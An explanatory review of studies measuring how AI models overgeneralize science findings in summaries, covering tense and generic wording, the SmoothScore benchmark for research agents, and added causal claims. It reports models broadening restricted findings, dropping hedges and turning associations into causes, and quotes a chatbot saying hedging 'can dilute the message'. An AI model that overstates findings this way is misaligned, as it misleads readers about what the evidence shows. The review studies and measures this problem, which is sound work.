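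The study was large enough to make a large effect of tense unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the past tense on the estimated percentage runs from about −1 to +3 points. The average estimates are far below the 95% for purple feathers, which fits Tessler and Goodman's explanation, since most adults know that treatments often fail. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers must limit their claims explicitly, although even "some" lowered the estimate by only four points.

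*Generics in science communication* (2026) reached a different result. Peters, DeJesus and three colleagues asked 432 people to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, and collected 100 responses from the chatbots ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on a five-point scale of how widely a conclusion applies, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and 0.05 points higher on credibility.

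The conflict with Clelland and Haigh is smaller than these averages suggest, because the 0.36 combines laypeople, experts and chatbots. The paper reports how much the effect of tense differed between groups, and weighting those differences by group size gives a drop of roughly 0.25 points for laypeople, 0.5 for biomedical researchers and 0.75 for psychologists. The gain in credibility also came mainly from the researchers.

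The question raters were asked may explain some of the remaining difference. A scale that starts at "only to the people studied" reminds them that there was a sample, whereas an estimate of how many patients would benefit does not. The past tense probably makes a claim seem slightly narrower to lay readers and much narrower to specialists. Both studies changed the verb but left the subject general, as in "statins reduced" or "helped patients", so they provide no evidence about sentences that name the sample with a phrase such as "among 412 nurses".

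### How experts and chatbots read generics

The 2026 study also compared how the groups read the same generics. The table shows differences from laypeople, in points on the five-point scales.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

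The laypeople in this study had no graduate degree, but 93% had a bachelor's degree, so the gap between researchers and the general public may be larger than the one measured here. Scientists from other fields and other highly educated people did not differ clearly from laypeople. Peters and his co-authors take this as a sign that knowledge of the field matters more than education in general. But these two groups had only 20 and 19 members, too few to rule out that they differ from laypeople as much as psychologists do.

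Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished more sharply than laypeople between generic and past-tense versions, which suggests that they noticed the broader wording and distrusted it. If they had read generics narrowly by silently adding the usual qualifications, spelling those out should have made little difference to them. Researchers nonetheless write many generics. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that people generalize automatically, often without intending to. Word limits and a preference for simple sentences could also lead researchers to write generics.

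At the end of the survey, participants chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of those who chose, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense and 6% preferred the bare generic. Some participants disliked the past tense because it could imply that a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not".

The 2024 review of medical journals counted "the study suggests that people with X benefit from Y" as a generic with a frame around it, but the 2026 study treated the same construction as a hedged claim and contrasted it with generics. A grading scheme that followed the 2024 rule would therefore penalize the wording that most people in the 2026 study considered best.

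### What a model's ratings can show

The researchers asked the chatbots for "what you yourself think is the right response", but they do not treat the answers as beliefs. They argue that the ratings show a stable association between certain wordings and high scores, which might help explain why AI summaries contain so many generics. The 50 responses from each chatbot are repeated samples from one system, unlike answers from 50 people, so collecting more would give a more precise result for that system but no information about others.

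A high rating can also reflect knowledge about the finding. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research, and it may be right that statins work in many populations. The survey did not separate how broad a sentence sounds from how widely the finding holds.

Comparing versions of the same finding partly avoids this problem, because the background knowledge stays the same. Hedges lowered the chatbots' ratings of generality about as much as they lowered laypeople's. By the same rough calculation as before, the past tense made almost no difference to either chatbot's ratings. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as equally general may not preserve the past tense in a summary.

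A model's ratings and choices in a survey may not match what it writes. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic as the best wording in 52% of its responses, which would fit a habit of writing generics. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in only 4% and preferred the past tense in 40%, yet a DeepSeek model changed "was associated" to "is associated" in its summary of the bariatric surgery study.

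## How often do AI summaries broaden a study's findings?

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries, including the one of the bariatric surgery study. They report that three popular models overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Their definitions and published counts imply that both this range and the "nearly five times" figure from their comparison with expert summaries depend on verb tense rather than on generic wording or advice.

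### How the test worked

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of four medical journals, such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, and four journals covering other sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles about clinical studies from the medical journals, each with a matching expert summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some of these models also wrote a total of 600 summaries of the articles. Four of the ten were in wide use in January 2024, and the other six were newer models tested in March 2025.

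The models received one of three requests. The first only asked for a summary. The second included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

Coders then checked the statements of results in each source and summary for three markers: generics, the present tense and advice (termed "action guiding"). They classed a text with at least one marker as "generalized" and any other text as "restricted". Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralization in two ways. They counted the generalized summaries whose source was restricted, and they calculated the net rise, which is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. For example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted medical abstracts and narrowed 3 generalized ones, a net rise of 45.

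Two experts coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing which came from a model, and the paper mentions blinding only for this coder. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas between 0.79 and 0.95. This is high agreement for a judgment about wording, though it helps that coders can see a verb's tense directly.

### Results by model

The newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these were already generalized, so a summary could broaden only the other 80. The table shows how many of the 80 each model broadened.

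| Model | Simple request | Step-by-step request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 57 (71%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 58 (73%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 51 (64%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 26 (33%) | 8 (10%) |

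Peters and Chin-Yee divide by all 100 abstracts, which gives lower percentages. Their highest figure, 73%, is for LLaMA 3.3 when asked for accuracy. In its press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University describes this as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That exaggerates the result, because the researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were true.

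They conclude that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, and that no Claude model's summaries were. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, differs little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its odds ratio is 2.4, with a p-value of 0.047 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference), compared with 2.3 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither p-value meets the threshold of 0.025 that the methods section sets for this analysis.

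The paired counts are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the findings of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 25,000 tries. The Claude models broadened findings less than most others, but at least one of them clearly tended to broaden them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple request, the number of generalized summaries of the 100 medical abstracts rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 50 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 65 (ChatGPT-4o), then fell to 41 (ChatGPT-4.5). However, they used these older models through a programming interface and the newer ones through chat websites, which may add hidden instructions. The cleanest comparison is between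 the two LLaMA models, which they accessed in the same way. The older model produced 51 generalized summaries and the newer one produced 89.

### Tense alone decided the verdict

For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also published how many of the 200 summaries acquired each marker.

| Model and request | Broadened a restricted source | Past to present tense | Non-generic to generic | Description to advice |
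|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 33 | 33 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple | 41 | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 39 | 39 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 47 | 47 | 47 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 43 | 43 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude 2, simple | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

In every row, the total equals the tense count, and the number of summaries that narrowed their source equals the number of present-to-past changes.

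This is because generics and recommendations, such as "should be considered", are in the present tense by definition. Any summary or source with one of the three markers therefore contains a present-tense claim. A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it stated a result in the present tense and its source did not, and generic wording or advice could not change that.

With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries, but only 41 summaries counted as broadened. At least 10 summaries with new generics were therefore not counted, because their sources already contained some other present-tense claim. Conversely, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the request for accuracy changed the tense in 33 summaries but introduced generics in only 31, so at least two summaries counted as overgeneralizations without a new generic. Peters and Chin-Yee say the change to a generic was the most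 frequent, which is true in six of the table's eight rows. They did not publish this breakdown for the newer models.

Two of their examples count equally, although one summary changed much more than the other. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 changed the verb, writing that it "does not significantly increase" them. The other abstract reported that weekly injections of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the result for body mass index.

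Lay readers seem to understand "helped patients" and "helps patients" in much the same way, so many of the counted changes may mislead few people. The measure would also be easy to satisfy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to summarize results in the past tense. Summaries that followed it would score almost perfectly even if they broadened the finding about the 412 nurses to "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes".

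### Most science abstracts left no room for a rise

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized. Twenty of these were medical and the other 88 came from the science journals, so a summary could broaden only 12 science abstracts.

Subtracting the medical counts from the totals gives the results for science abstracts. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the number of generalized texts from 20 to 50 for medical abstracts, but only from 88 to 91 for science abstracts. Across all the older models and requests, the net change for science abstracts ranged from a fall of 7 to a rise of 7. Nearly all the measured overgeneralization therefore comes from medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense.

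This does not show that models summarize other sciences more faithfully. If an abstract contains one cautious sentence in the present tense, a summary can extend every finding in the abstract to all of humanity without affecting the count. A fairer test would pair each finding in the source with the same finding in the summary and check whether it became broader.

### The comparison with expert summaries

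The figure of "nearly five times" comes from the 100 full articles. The AI summaries' odds of containing generalized conclusions were 6.72 times those of the articles and 4.85 times those of the expert summaries from *Journal Watch*. The expert summaries and the articles did not differ clearly in how often they contained such conclusions.

These are odds ratios because the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of an outcome. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient comparing LLaMA 3.3 with the abstracts is 3.672, and e^3.672 is about 39. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as a tendency 39 times as strong. But 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized, so no model could have produced more than five times as many generalized texts. LLaMA 3.3 produced 89 with the simple request, about 4.5 times as many.

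The odds ratio of 4.85 likewise corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.7 if half of the expert summaries were generalized. That share is plausible, given how many *Journal Watch* summaries contained generics in the 2024 review.

The overall figure is also an average of very different results. Relative to the expert summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4 summarized the articles three times, with odds ratios of 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4 that were already old in 2025, and none came from a Claude model.

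*Journal Watch* is a demanding standard because its contributors are experts writing for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have more reason to exaggerate, and the Cardiff results suggest that the models would do much better in a comparison with press releases.

### Temperature and the request for accuracy

The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half of the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be generalized at 0. They recommend the lower setting for important summaries, but many chat websites do not let users change the temperature.

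Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized summary by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), which would turn a 50% chance into about 66%. The effect differed greatly between models. DeepSeek's generalized summaries of the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The step-by-step request had no clear effect overall, although it made DeepSeek's summaries broader and LLaMA 3.3's narrower.

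Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the word "inaccuracies" may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The requests may instead have changed the length or layout of the summaries. A single present-tense claim is enough for a summary to count as generalized, so longer summaries are more likely to include one, and the regressions did not adjust for length. The researchers also tried only one wording of the request, so their result is a poor basis for advising people never to ask for accuracy.

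### Why might models overgeneralize?

One proposed cause is the text that models learn from. In Utrecht University's press release, Chin-Yee says that human experts also draw overly general conclusions, for example from Western samples to all people, and that models may have learned to do the same. The many generics in research articles are consistent with this explanation. But it does not explain why a model would broaden an abstract's restricted claims when it is given that abstract to summarize, or why newer models would do so more often.

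As a possible explanation for that, Peters and Chin-Yee point to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. Raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable. If so, "the drug helps patients" would get a higher rating than "the drug helped 30% of patients in this trial", and the model would learn to write the first kind of sentence. Earlier studies they cite found that such training can make models express unwarranted confidence and hedge less. They also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one.

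The 2025 experiment tested neither explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a "research preview" and overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, as they would expect if the final stages of training caused overgeneralization. This is weak support, because it concerns one model and the label does not indicate how much training on ratings that model had received. A proper test would compare summaries by the same model before and after that training.

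The survey in *Generics in science communication* provides some indirect evidence. When ChatGPT-5 chose a bare generic as the best way to report a result, its stated reason was often that such wording is confident, direct and easy for non-experts to use. One response included the warning that hedging "can dilute the message". Raters are thought to reward these qualities. But a model's stated reasons may not reflect what caused its choice, and the survey did not examine how training shaped the model's answers.

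A summary can also be too broad because the model was given only the part of the paper with the strongest claims. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions. A model given only the abstract may therefore summarize it faithfully and still overstate the article's findings. Because a model produced the ratings, they share the uncertainty of other automatic ratings of claim strength.

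### What newer tests find

The models in the 2025 test are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat on current ones. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes a very small repeat, using the three requests to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The kinds of generalization Peters and Chin-Yee describe "did not reliably appear". Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and one article is too few to show even a large change in the rate.

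Broader tests of faithfulness have produced conflicting results on how newer models compare with people. Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models without knowing who had written them. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for faithfulness and informativeness. The human advantage grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training.

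*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports the opposite for cancer research. A panel of five language models and three experts rated AI summaries as 89% faithful and human plain-language summaries as 62% faithful. But the AI figure is for ten scientific summaries of papers on prostate cancer. The human summaries came from a different collection and were written for lay readers, so added background may have lowered their scores. The three experts agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.43). Neither study counted changes of scope separately, so they don't show whether newer models overgeneralize less.

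### SmoothScore

The most recent measurements of overstatement concern research agents, which search the web, consult many documents and write a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if part of the cited evidence supports it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their program, SmoothScore, uses language models for every step:

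1. It extracts the main conclusions of a report, usually four to eight, with their hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for support, and another searches for findings that contradict or limit it.
3. It works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. It assigns each piece of evidence to an aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
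5. A model judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by how much repair it needs.

A conclusion scores 1 if it can stay as it is and 2 if it needs an extra caveat. A score of 3 means something important has to change, such as the scope or the degree of confidence. A score of 4 means the conclusion must become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a score of 5 means it needs replacing. One report claimed that image-recognition models of a certain design require "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data). The cited papers showed these advantages only in particular comparisons, so the claim scored 4.

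Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to seven systems, each of which answered up to 125 research questions. The next table combines their four sets of questions and covers 5,674 conclusions.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 26% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 56% | 6% |
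| QUEST | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 91% | 33% |

Even the best systems thus overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions in ways the judge considered important. Some questions seemed to make overstatement more likely. When a user asked which of two methods was more promising, for example, the agents tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports and usually cited the most documents, but within any one system, citing more documents made little difference.

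The percentages depend on how accurately GPT-5 scored the conclusions. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 96%. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score in 56% of cases and coming within one point in 93%. However, that researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more, so the table may overstate how often a human reader would object.

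Other judges would have produced different percentages. For the conclusions by GPT Luna 5.6 in this sample, GPT-5 gave an average score of 1.7, the first researcher gave 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 2.9. All the judges agreed with the researcher that Luna smoothed least, DR Tulu more and Gemini most, so the ranking of these three is fairly secure. The human check did not include the other four systems, so it cannot confirm the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

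### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

The figures of 73% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 do not show that models have improved, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted whole summaries, whereas SmoothScore scores single conclusions. The tasks also differ, since a model condensing one abstract does not have to reconcile conflicting studies.

The two tests also use different standards. Suppose an AI writes "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" based on the nurses' study. Peters and Chin-Yee would count this as an overgeneralization if the abstract used only the past tense. SmoothScore would compare the sentence with all the studies the report cites. The sentence could score 1 if they consistently supported it, or 3 if several found the pattern only at moderate intake. Changing "have" to "had" would reverse the result in the 2025 test but probably not change the SmoothScore. SmoothScore also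 has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether people writing reports from the same documents would overstate the findings less.

### Reading the documents reduces overstatement

Unlike the 2025 study, the SmoothScore study includes an experiment on a possible cause. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts. Their median length was 585 characters, which is shorter than most abstracts, so they were unlikely to include a study's limitations.

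The researchers had both models answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, they supplied the full text of the documents the model had originally cited. In some runs, they told the model to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
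| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each measure helped somewhat on its own, but the two together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. The reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions, so the improvement did not come from stripping out content.

Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy did harm, perhaps because it was only about avoiding inaccuracies, while the instructions that helped dealt with the strength of claims. Du and colleagues also reduced the loss of hedges in medical summaries by telling models to preserve uncertainty. A specific instruction therefore looks more promising than a general request for accuracy, though nobody has compared the two on the same models and texts.

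## How often do AI summaries turn an association into a cause?

Neither Peters and Chin-Yee's test nor SmoothScore measures how often a model changes "coffee was associated with fewer strokes" to "coffee prevents strokes". Other researchers have counted this change, but they first had to decide which words are causal, and readers disagree about that.

### Which words sound causal?

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing seemed to cause another. "Makes" and "increases" sounded the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". "Might cause", "linked" and "associated with" sounded the least causal, and readers did not consistently tell them apart. To many people, "coffee might prevent stroke" and "coffee is associated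 with fewer strokes" therefore sound about equally causal, although only the first mentions a cause.

Someone who grades summaries by their effect on readers would ignore changes within the weakest group but count a change from that group to "can prevent" or "prevents". *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) uses the same cutoff. Its classifier found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from research abstracts.

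Experts do not treat "associated with" as neutral either. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,170 studies without random assignment from 18 leading medical and epidemiology journals. Trained reviewers picked out the sentence in each abstract that linked the exposure to the outcome, and rated how strongly it implied a cause. They found no causal implication in 13.8% of the abstracts, a weak one in 34.2%, a moderate one in 33.2% and a strong one in 18.7%. More than half of the abstracts thus implied a cause at least moderately, though only nine used "cause" as the main linking word. The most common was "associate", in 45.7%.

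The reviewers also rated the words out of context, and 26 of 47 gave "associate" at least some causal meaning. The word seemed more causal in context, where they rated 78.6% of the linking sentences containing it above "none". *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports that at least half of the reviewers also read "link" and "predict" as suggesting a cause. "Cause" was the only word they nearly agreed on.

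These results suggest that no list of causal words can reliably measure what readers will conclude. A list that includes "associate" flags almost half of the abstracts in leading journals, while a list without it misses sentences that most of the reviewers considered at least faintly causal. Some words also change their meaning with the grammar. "People with X had lower Y" can be a plain description, while "X lowered Y" makes X the cause.

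A list of verbs will also miss causal claims phrased as advice. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those the recommendation implied a cause more strongly than the sentence linking the exposure to the outcome did. An AI summary might keep "coffee was associated with fewer strokes" but add that people at risk of stroke should consider drinking more of it, which makes sense only if coffee prevents strokes.

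Training coders better may not solve the problem. The reviewers had an hour of instruction, practice articles and a forum for discussing hard cases, yet two of them working independently gave the same rating to only 35.1% of the linking sentences. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.29. The Cardiff coders agreed far more often, but they applied fixed levels to particular wordings, whereas Haber and colleagues asked their reviewers what a sentence implied. Coders can reliably record that a summary replaced "associated with" with "prevents", even though they can't reliably judge how causal "associated with" was to begin with.

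Haber and colleagues conclude, more radically, that avoiding causal words adds little clarity and that researchers should instead state openly whether their question is causal. Most of the studies did seem interested in causes, and 80% of those reviewed in full discussed in theory how the exposure might relate causally to the outcome. This is a good argument against banning causal words from observational research, but a weaker defense of a summarizer who adds them, because a reader will take the stronger verb as the researchers' own.

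### Causal claims in the research itself

A causal claim in a summary may repeat one from the source. In a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Calvin Isch and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how common such claims are. One of their opening examples is the Nurses' Health Study. Analyses of its data linked estrogen therapy after menopause to a lower cardiovascular risk, but randomized trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women.

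Isch and colleagues studied cross-sectional research, which measures everything at a single point in time. Such research supports causal claims even less than the invented six-year coffee study does, because it can't show which of two things came first. According to the news site Silicon Canals, they searched five databases for keywords and removed studies that followed people over time or used designs that can support causal conclusions. Of the 194,631 social science articles left, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and passed 60% by 2024.

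GPT-4o labeled a set of texts, and the researchers checked its labels against those of expert coders. They then trained a smaller language model on the labels to classify the rest. GPT-4o was usually right when it labeled a text causal, but it missed some texts that the experts considered causal, so the 46.3% may be slightly too low. The number of unjustified claims, however, may be too high. When two of the researchers read a sample of articles from prestigious journals, only 68% were strictly cross-sectional, and some of the others may have had better grounds for causal wording.

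Causal language was more common in abstracts from higher-ranked journals (54.4%) than in those from lower-ranked ones (43.3%). By 2024 the rate ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research. The classifier also found causal claims in 12.9% of the articles in a journal that explicitly forbids them.

The body of an article can also make causal claims that its abstract avoids. The team compared abstracts with full texts for 100 articles, 25 of which had purely descriptive abstracts. In 11 of those 25, the same claim appeared in causal form somewhere in the full text. If a model's summary of such an article makes the causal claim, a grader who checks only the abstract will wrongly conclude that the model added it.

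### People and GPT-4.1 summarizing the same abstracts

Isch and colleagues then tested what readers conclude from causal wording. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and each read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals. A control group answered questions about the topic before reading. The others read one of four versions of the abstract and summarized in their own words what the study showed. The researchers also gave the four versions to GPT-4.1. The next table gives the share of summaries that made causal claims, as reported by Silicon Canals.

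| Version of the abstract | Summaries by people | Summaries by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with its causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, with a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish a cause on its own | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and feedback labeled "AI" about problems of interpretation | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten with the same content in purely associational wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

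A causal summary of an original abstract is faithful because the abstract makes the same claim. The rewritten abstracts contain no causal claims, so any causal claim in a summary of one is an addition. GPT-4.1 added one in about nine out of ten summaries, and people added one in about half.

The top and bottom rows show that the abstract's wording had little effect on how often GPT-4.1 wrote causal summaries. Removing every causal phrase lowered its rate by fewer than 10 percentage points, compared with 22 points for people. Most of its causal summaries of the original abstracts were therefore faithful by luck, because GPT-4.1 would probably have written them in causal terms even if the abstracts had not.

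In the middle rows, the source contained both a causal claim and a warning about it, so a summary that repeated only the claim left out a caveat but added no new claim. The note changed GPT-4.1's summaries far more than the rewriting did. GPT-4.1 may have treated the note as an instruction. People's summaries changed more in response to the rewriting, and the note's small effect on them was not statistically significant.

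The 89.8% rate needs some caution because it comes from one model and 28 abstracts. It also depends on how a program sorted the summaries into causal and non-causal. A program that counts words such as "shapes" or "influences" as causal will report a higher rate than one that counts only "causes" and "prevents". Counting too many words as causal is unlikely to account for most of the 89.8%, however, since the same model's rate fell to 30.3% when the abstract came with a warning and feedback. Isch and colleagues also say that their experiments with people and with models answer different questions, so the table does not show which of the two does better.

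Judging by their other answers, many readers may have added a cause because they already held a causal belief about the topic. Reading an abstract barely changed people's beliefs, compared with the group that answered before reading. None of the altered versions detectably changed whether readers thought that changing one variable would change the other. The rewriting and the note did lower agreement that the study provided causal evidence, but on average people still leaned towards yes. A language model could similarly add causal beliefs it absorbed from its training text.

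### Requests for plain language and for caution

The most useful results for grading current models come from a follow-up with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model summarized 100 of the cross-sectional articles under four prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level or asked about the research's real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did.

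A rise of this kind sets a minimum for how often the models added or strengthened a causal claim. If 40 of 100 abstracts make an unhedged causal claim and 60 of their summaries do, at least 20 summaries must go further than their abstracts, and the number is higher if other summaries toned a claim down. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, the models both removed hedges and introduced causal claims where the articles had used only associational wording.

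Simple vocabulary may explain part of the effect, because many of the everyday verbs that could replace the abstract "is associated with", such as "helps", "raises" and "cuts", are causal. This would be the "message creep" that the Cardiff team suspected in press releases. The request for real-world significance probably leads to causal claims for a different reason. A finding matters in practice mostly if people can act on it, and that requires a cause, as with the recommendations in medical abstracts.

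A prompt that explicitly asked for caution had the opposite effect, lowering causal language to an average of 5.0% across the five models. Silicon Canals notes an inconsistency in the paper. The main text says the prompt reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1, but a figure caption mentions no exception.

*When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, the university's own account from the Annenberg School for Communication, adds that some prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts. Overstatement here is judged against the design of the studies. If a cross-sectional study's abstract says "coffee prevents stroke" and the summary says "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes", the summary corrects the overstatement but also changes the abstract's claim. A scoring scheme that penalizes only exaggeration would accept this correction, while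 a strict test of faithfulness to the source would mark it down.

The 5.0% also doesn't show whether the models matched their wording to the evidence or just avoided causal verbs. All the articles were cross-sectional, so a model could do well by never using such a verb. The same habit would understate the findings of a randomized trial, where the researchers may have established that "the drug reduced brain damage". A fair test of a caution prompt would mix trials with observational studies and count both overstated and understated causal claims. The source's wording would not always be enough to identify the type of study, because "associate" was the most common linking word even in the 105 randomized trials that Haber and colleagues examined.

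Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference under any prompt. Full documents reduced overstatement in the SmoothScore experiment, but there they mostly replaced short search excerpts, not whole abstracts. The full texts of cross-sectional articles are also poor examples of cautious wording, since Isch and colleagues found at least one causal statement in 81.8% of those they could search.

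### Headlines about absurd correlations

In an earlier experiment, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) took 100 abstracts from a website that collects spurious correlations, such as one between an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. They told three models to act as journalists and write a headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines by hand into correlational, conditional causal ("may be driving"), direct causal and no claim, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.80.

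GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), by the same team, repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts and found rates of 35.4% for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to write as senior researchers presenting their own findings on a university website, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini wrote causal headlines for about 30% of the abstracts, and Claude again had the lowest rate.

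Carro and colleagues compare these figures with the 22% rate an earlier study found for press releases written by people. The comparison is loose because those releases were about real research. The headline rates also include conditional claims such as "might cause", which readers in the 2017 experiments did not consistently distinguish from "linked". The rates would be lower without these claims.

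The percentages also include headlines that repeated causal claims already in the abstracts. The subject matter could bias the result either way. A model may be less likely to write that a first name moves a company's share price, or more likely to if it detects a joke. "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counted as a direct causal claim, but few readers would believe it.

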